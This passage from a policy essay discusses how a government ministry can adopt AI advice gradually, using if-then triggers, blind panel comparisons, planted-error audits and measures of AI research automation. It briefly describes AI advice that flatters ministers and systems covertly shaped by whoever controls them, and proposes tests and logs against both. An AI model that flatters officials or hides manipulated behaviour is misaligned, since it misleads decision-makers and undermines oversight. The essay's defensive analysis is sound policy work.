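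The critic also objected that the paper offers no evidence that gradual adoption is safer than a rush, that government spending on AI may bring dangerous systems sooner, and that good regulation is held back by a lack of will rather than competence. Vaintrob thought the government needed both will and competence, and that its spending mattered little compared with that of private customers. She remained confident about gradual adoption but wanted to see more analysis. The objection about gradual adoption is the most serious one for an agency, because slow adoption delays the benefits, and nobody has compared agencies that adopted AI gradually with similar ones that hurried.

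Someone could also subvert the advice. Vaintrob warns that whoever controls a government system might shape its behaviour in ways that are hard to notice or reverse. She proposes testing systems before use, limiting their access to data, and continuing to check them afterwards. Flattery is a less sinister version of the same problem and easier to test for. The agency can ask the same question twice, saying first that the minister favours a plan and then that the minister opposes it. If the recommendation changes with the minister's view, the advice is unreliable.

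Even honest and accurate AI can weaken the checks on government power. The 2026 Forethought proposals point out that accountability rests partly on officials and soldiers who refuse unlawful orders. South Korean commanders refused such orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024 and probably prevented something worse. A government that replaced such people with obedient machines would lose this protection. The proposals therefore include logs of all government use of AI, automatic alerts to oversight bodies, stronger rights for whistleblowers, and AI tools for legislatures and courts. They also call for "law-following AI", which would put the law above its instructions, although its supporters still have to decide which laws it should follow and how it should judge unclear cases.

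The proposals include the caveat that such rules may slow adoption. The loss of checks is smaller with decision support because people still make the decisions, but this helps only if officials can reject the advice without harming their careers. Auditors should hold the logs, because a minister who could read them would know which officials had been asking awkward questions.

Money spent on obsolete systems is the most predictable waste. An agency can limit it by signing contracts of about a year and by keeping its data, test questions and written procedures separate from any particular model. Following Vaintrob's advice not to make safeguards depend on one technology reduces the same risk, because the agency won't have to rewrite them for every new model.

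### How to write a trigger

A usable trigger specifies a measurable event, a source for the measurement, a threshold, an action and a review date. It should also specify who will take the action and by when. "We will expand the programme when AI is good enough" is not a trigger, because people can keep disagreeing about whether AI has reached that point. The review date matters because tests become less informative over time, and a threshold that looked demanding in 2027 may be meaningless by 2030.

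Fist and colleagues recommend "if-then" commitments of this kind for AI research. One example is a commitment triggered by an AI that finds an efficient attack on widely used encryption. They think concrete thresholds could help opponents agree, since much of the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do. Someone who doubts that AI will ever reach the threshold can accept the plan, expecting never to carry it out. They see the main value in planning the response beforehand, and don't insist that anyone follow the plan exactly.

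Noise can set off a trigger. If a quarterly score has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold by luck each quarter, it has a 72% chance of doing so at least once in three years. Requiring two crossings in a row cuts this to about 10% but adds a three-month delay.

### Half the labour of machine-learning researchers

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if each advance in AI is modest, decision-makers may never agree that something serious has begun. They suggest agreeing in advance on what marks the start of an intelligence explosion, for example AI having automated 50% of the labour of machine-learning researchers. They specify an event and a threshold but no source, action or review date. "Half the labour" can also mean several things, and the answer from OpenAI's 2026 figures depends on which meaning is used.

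| Meaning | Figure | Reached at OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all working time, human and AI | 3.1 AI workdays per human workday, or 76% (August) | Yes, in summer 2026 |
| Half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks given to AI, without human help | More than half of the successful ones needed at least one human intervention (January to July) | No |
| Half of high-level planning | A minimal share of AI output (August) | Probably not |

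The first row is the easiest to misread. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the figure as more than three days of research output for each human day, but OpenAI had measured how long AI agents ran, and an agent can run for eight hours without producing anything useful. The task figure is also hard to generalise, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over.

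The answer also depends on the starting date. Suppose researchers spent half of January writing code, and AI now writes all of it. They will use the freed time for planning and checking, so AI has automated half of the labour they did in January but none of the labour they do today. The trigger might also come long before any explosion. If AI did half of the work instantly and the other half took as long as before, research would only double in speed.

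Better measurements would help, but they don't settle what to do. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics, including how researchers spend their time, how many researchers companies employ, and the share of research budgets spent on computing. They say no single metric tracks automation perfectly. For example, buying more chips raises computing's share of a company's research budget even if the company automates nothing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that the companies publishing such metrics, including Anthropic, have not proposed thresholds at which they would impose any limits.

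An auditor could make the event measurable by fixing a sample of research tasks from one month, weighting each by the hours it took people, and checking twice a year what share of them AI can finish unaided. Even then, a ministry should use the result only to bring forward its next review. Faster AI research doesn't guarantee better advice on pensions or railways, so decisions about spending need a test of the advice itself.

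### A ministry's three-stage plan

A hypothetical transport ministry wants AI to help draft advice for its ministers. In stage 1, during 2027, it spends $2 million on rules, training and putting its files in order. In stage 2, from January 2028, 50 officials use a rented system at a cost of $1 million a year. Stage 3 extends the system to the whole ministry, which takes a year and costs $12 million.

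From January 2027, an outside panel compares 400 pairs of briefings each quarter, one in each pair written by staff and the other by AI, without knowing which is which. If the panel prefers the AI's version half the time, the AI has matched the staff. During the trial, auditors also plant 60 errors a quarter in the AI's advice and count how many the officials pass on. The auditors correct any that remain before the advice reaches a minister.

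| Part | Trigger for expanding | Trigger for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The panel prefers the AI's briefing | Officials pass on a planted error |
| Source | Outside panel | Auditors |
| Threshold | 40% of pairs, two quarters in a row | More than 20% of errors in any quarter |
| Action | The ministry's top official starts stage 3 at once | The same official suspends the system for ministerial advice within a week |
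| Review date | January 2031 | Every January |

The 40% threshold comes from the lead time. Stage 3 takes a year, and the ministry guesses that the odds of the panel preferring the AI will grow by 50% a year. At that rate, odds of 2 to 3 (40%) would become even in one year, the time Stage 3 takes.

If progress is faster, waiting until the AI wins 40% of pairs is too late. The ministry therefore adds a second route to expansion. It starts stage 3 after a single reading if the AI wins at least 25% of pairs and its odds of winning have doubled within 12 months. In the next table, those odds start at 1 to 4. Under steady progress they grow by 50% every year. Under accelerating progress they grow by 50% in the first year, 200% in the second and 500% in the third.

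| | Steady | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| AI preferred, January 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| January 2028 | 27% | 27% |
| January 2029 | 36% | 53% |
| January 2030 | 46% | 87% |
| Stage 3 starts | October 2029 | July 2028 |
| AI matches staff | June 2030 | November 2028 |
| Whole ministry ready | October 2030 | July 2029 |
| Delay | 4 months | 7 months |

After a year, the ministry cannot tell the two paths apart, but it doesn't need to. Without the second route, it would start stage 3 in January 2029 on the accelerating path and be ready 13 months late. The second route needs a large sample because chance would make steady progress look like a doubling in nearly one quarter in five with 100 pairs, compared with 3% or 4% of quarters with 400.

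If progress stalls at 27%, the ministry never starts stage 3. By the January 2031 review, it has spent $5 million, compared with at least $14 million if it had bought everything at the start. It still has trained staff and usable files.

One bad quarter is enough to trigger a stop, because an unnecessary pause would delay work by a few weeks, while a missed failure could reach a minister. If officials actually pass on 10% of errors, this rule will trigger a stop by chance in fewer than 1% of quarters. If they pass on 30%, it will trigger one in about 94% of quarters. The Kenyan clinicians' error rate would have triggered a stop immediately.

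This trigger may well fire on the accelerating path when the advice is at its best. As the system improves, officials meet fewer real errors and may stop looking for them, so they miss more of the planted ones. The ministry should then retrain its staff and repeat the test before restoring the system. Buying a more accurate model instead could make the officials even less careful.
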